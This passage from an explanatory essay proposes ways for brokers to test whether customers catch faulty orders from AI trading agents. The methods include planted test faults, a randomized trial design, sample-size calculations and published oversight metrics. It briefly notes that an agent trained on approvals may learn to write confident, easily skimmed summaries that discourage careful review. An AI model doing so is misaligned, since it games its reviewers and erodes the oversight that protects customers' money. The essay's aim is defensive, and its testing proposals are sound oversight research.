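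A narrow rule could close much of this gap by requiring every broker that accepts orders from agents to let customers set a few numerical limits. The broker would have to enforce those limits on its own servers, keep a record of each version of them, and stop the agent on request. The rule would apply regardless of who supplied the agent, so nobody would have to decide whether the agent was giving advice. It would also leave brokers free to decide when to ask for approval and what to show on the screen. The Australian and British restrictions on CFDs are an encouraging precedent for limiting the product itself. The rule wouldn't stop an agent from making a bad investment within its limits, and a broker could weaken it by setting very high default limits.

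## Testing whether users catch faulty orders

A broker can test its limits by sending its own server an order that breaks one. Testing whether customers notice faulty orders that pass every limit is harder, because the figures a broker already collects can look the same whether or not customers read the orders.

### Why approval rates and stop buttons mislead

Suppose 3% of agents' orders are faulty and customers approve 97% of all orders. The customers may have refused exactly the faulty orders, or they may have refused 3% of all orders at random and approved about 97% of the faulty ones.

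A change in the approval rate is also ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports rising approval and declining scrutiny among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents. On its own, the rise in approval could have meant that the agents were improving. Mitchell and colleagues warn against treating approvals as a sign of success when training or adjusting an agent. Tired users approve quickly, so the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

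A stop button that nobody presses is equally hard to interpret, since the agent may be working well or the customers may not be looking. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, use the existence of a stop button as an example of what an auditor could tick off on a checklist. An auditor could instead watch people supervise a system and record whether they detect its errors and step in. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are expensive and that results from one setting may not apply in another, so they suggest using a checklist first and running a test where it leaves doubt. A checklist will nearly always leave doubt about the oversight of trading agents. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes.

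Mitchell and colleagues propose several signs that a reviewer's attention is slipping. She may spend less time reviewing while approving at the same rate, disagree with the agent less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. A broker's app could easily log all of these, but they don't directly measure whether she catches faulty orders. When Dissanayake and colleagues gave programmers code with hidden faults, people did some extra checking in 65 of 71 cases. Only 35 of those checks produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, and people fixed it in 28 cases. A broker that counted taps on "see details" as careful reviews could therefore overestimate how well users check orders.

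### Planting known errors

A more direct method is to plant an error and see whether the reviewer catches it. Airports have done this for years with X-ray machines that sometimes add a stored image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

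Similar ideas exist for AI. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, recommends regularly inserting anomalies where this harms nobody and recording how accurately and quickly people respond. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI developers report the share of planted flaws that get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers. A broker could similarly count how many planted faults its limits blocked, how many a reviewing model blocked, and how many reached the customer.

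Planted errors can also show how well measures that are easier to collect predict whether users catch mistakes. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested one line of code at a time and occasionally suggested a wrong one, such as counting down instead of up. Students who accepted more suggestions with a single keystroke tended to miss more of the planted errors (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect). Part of this correlation is automatic, because someone who accepts nearly every suggestion will also accept the wrong ones. Students who spent longer looking at suggestions tended to miss fewer errors, but this correlation was much weaker (-0.26).

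### Blocking the order

A broker that plants faulty orders to test its customers must make sure that a customer who misses one doesn't lose money. The broker's server can create the faulty proposal, mark it in the broker's records and show it on the normal approval screen. The system that sends orders to the exchange then rejects any marked order, even if the customer approves it. The broker should first try this on accounts with play money.

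A planted order is never placed, but it could still harm a customer who doesn't know it was a test. If she approves a planted purchase and thinks she owns the shares, she might sell something else to make room for them, so the app has to tell her immediately that it didn't place the order. If she catches the fault, she might reasonably lose confidence in the agent and disconnect it. The app should explain that the order was a test as soon as she tries to stop the agent or change her mandate. The agent shouldn't see the planted order, or it might try to correct a trade it never made. The broker also shouldn't run tests in fast-moving markets or while a real request is waiting.

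The planted faults should be ones that limits can't catch, such as an order for a company with a similar name to the one the customer asked for, a repeat of yesterday's purchase, or a fourth chipmaker for a customer who has said they want a varied portfolio.

### A twelve-week trial

Suppose a broker wants to know whether an approval screen that shows the customer's instruction and the order's effect on her portfolio is safer than a plain prompt. It could run the trial like this:

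1. Recruit customers who have approvals turned on and whose agents propose about five orders a week that need approval. Publish the main outcome and the planned analysis before starting.
2. Randomly assign each customer to one of the two screens for the whole trial. Assigning each order separately would let what she learns from one screen affect how she reads the other.
3. Run it for 12 weeks, so that each customer sees about 60 real requests.
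4. Plant one fault in the second or third week and another in the last two weeks, at random times. About one request in 30 is then a test.
5. Let a random half of each group skip the early fault. If these customers do worse on the late one, the first test probably made the others more careful.
6. Compare everyone in the groups to which they were first assigned, including those who turn approvals off or stop using the agent.

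The fault rate matters because people miss more when faults are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from studies in which people searched images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. In some of this research, making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30% or 40%. People could still tell targets from other things about as well, but they more readily answered that no target was there. This shift was not reliably smaller among professionals than among novices. By contrast, in the four-screen study by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were faulty and each session lasted about 20 minutes.

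One fault in 30 requests is still more than a good agent would make, but at one in 200, most customers would see none in 12 weeks. Because a good agent's faults would be rarer than the planted ones, real customers would probably miss a somewhat larger share of them than the trial suggests.

Feedback needs the same care. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because they were repeatedly told there had been nothing to find. A visible mistake may briefly have the opposite effect. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is only weak evidence. These findings suggest keeping planted faults weeks apart and withholding each customer's full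 results until the end unless she needs them earlier.

### What to measure

The main outcome should be the share of planted faults that would have gone through. It has to include customers who turned approvals off, because otherwise a screen that annoys people into doing so can look safer than it is. Suppose customers with screen A approve 30% of the planted faults they see, but 40% of the customers have turned approvals off by the end. Without a prompt, nothing would stop those customers' faulty orders, so 58% of all the faults would get through. With screen B, customers approve 45% of the faults they see, but only 10% of the customers have turned approvals off. About 51% of all the faults would then get through, so B protects customers better.

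The broker also needs to know how many sound orders people refuse. Reviewers could compare a sample of real orders with each customer's mandate, without knowing which screen the customer used or how the price moved afterwards. Reviewers who knew the later price would be tempted to call losing trades faulty. Some customers will refuse a sound order because they have changed their minds, but this should happen about equally in both groups. The broker should decide beforehand how large an increase in refusals of sound orders it would accept, perhaps five percentage points.

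The measured time should include all the time the customer spends on supervision, including setting up any rules, as in Yan's study. Neither time nor confidence should be the main outcome, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a screen can make people faster and more confident without making them more accurate.

The trial should track turnover, in case a smoother interface leads customers to trade more. It should also track losses, though these results will rarely be conclusive. If returns vary as much as they did in the UK regulator's trial of trading apps, comparing two groups of 390 customers could reliably detect a difference in returns only if it were at least about six percentage points.

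A broker can run a drill to test monitoring and the stop button. In a play-money copy of a customer's account, the agent starts buying the same token every hour. The broker records how long it takes to send an alert, how long the customer takes to open it and how long she then takes to stop the agent. Pistillo and colleagues suggest splitting the response to AI incidents into similar stages. If most customers open the alert within ten minutes but take an hour to find the stop button, the screen needs fixing more than the alert.

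### How many customers it needs

Suppose the plain prompt lets 55% of planted faults through and the broker wants to be able to detect a fall to 45%. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.55 − 0.45)²

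The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle part measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference the broker wants to detect. The formula gives about 390. Halving the difference to five points would roughly quadruple that number.

The figure of 390 decisions per group assumes that each comes from a different customer. Two decisions by the same customer carry less information than decisions by two customers, because someone who misses one fault is more likely to miss the next. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the required number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of decisions per person and r is how similar one person's decisions are, from 0 to 1. With two planted faults per customer and an r of 0.3, which is only a guess, each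 group needs about 507 decisions from 254 customers. With six faults per customer, it needs 975 decisions from about 163 customers. Planting more faults therefore means recruiting fewer customers, but it also makes the trial less realistic.

If the broker mainly wants to know what happens once habits have formed, only the late fault matters, and the test again needs 390 customers per group. That is 780 people, about half a percent of the agentic accounts Robinhood had in September.

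By the same arithmetic, Hossain and colleagues would have needed about 455 independent decisions on unsafe actions per screen, instead of 120, to detect a difference as large as the one they saw between the consequence screen and the log. A researcher without access to a broker could run a large enough trial in a mock app with small real payments, though participants would have less at stake.

### Consent and realistic faults

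Hutchison and colleagues didn't tell their students about the wrong suggestions beforehand, because knowing would have defeated the purpose, and a university ethics board approved the deception. A broker has a weaker case for secrecy, since its customers are trying to manage their own money. It could tell them that some requests over the next three months will be tests that never become orders, without saying when, and ask for their consent. Customers should be able to refuse without penalty and withdraw at any time.

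People who know about the tests will probably read more carefully, as Pistillo and colleagues say of their own proposal, and volunteers may be more careful to begin with. The broker should therefore treat the results as a best case. If informed volunteers approve half the planted faulty orders, other customers are unlikely to do better.

Customers might also learn to spot test orders instead of real faults. In the airport study, screeners rated 34% of the planted images as showing a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners could start looking for badly inserted pictures and pay less attention to real weapons. Customers could similarly recognize a planted order if it always arrived at noon or was for shares nobody would buy.

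To avoid this, the broker could copy planted faults from real complaints and use each one only a few times. Before the trial, it could ask people to sort planted faults from real ones, and rewrite any that they pick out easily. Afterwards, it could ask customers what they had noticed. In *SusBench* (2025), researchers added manipulative features to shopping websites and interviewed 29 participants before explaining the study. Four suspected that the researchers had added the features, while the other 25 thought they belonged to the websites.

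### Who should see the results

A customer should see her own results, with an explanation of each fault she missed. Within the broker, only the people who run the tests should see results by name. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse this kind of monitoring to judge their staff. A broker could also misuse the results, for example by telling a customer who complains about a bad order that she usually approves faulty ones, or by offering looser settings to customers who rarely refuse orders. The consent form should prohibit both uses.

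Senior managers need the totals, as both data protection regulators recommend, and the financial regulator needs them too. If most customers miss the same fault, the broker should first change the screen or add a limit. Retraining makes more sense for airport screeners, who are paid to check, than for customers. The broker should also repeat the test after changing the model or the approval screen, since a new model may make different mistakes.

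Published results create a temptation to plant easy faults. A regulator could reduce it by keeping a shared collection of faults and choosing which ones each broker has to use. Brokers could then publish these figures once a year, separately for each approval screen:

- the share of planted faults that got through, counting customers with approvals turned off, along with the number of customers tested and how often the faults appeared
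- the share of sound orders that customers refused
- the share of agentic accounts with approvals turned off, and the share of all orders that went through without approval
- the median time customers took to stop a misbehaving agent in a drill
- the median account's yearly turnover and trading costs, as a percentage of its balance
- the share of agentic accounts that earned less than an index fund over the same period
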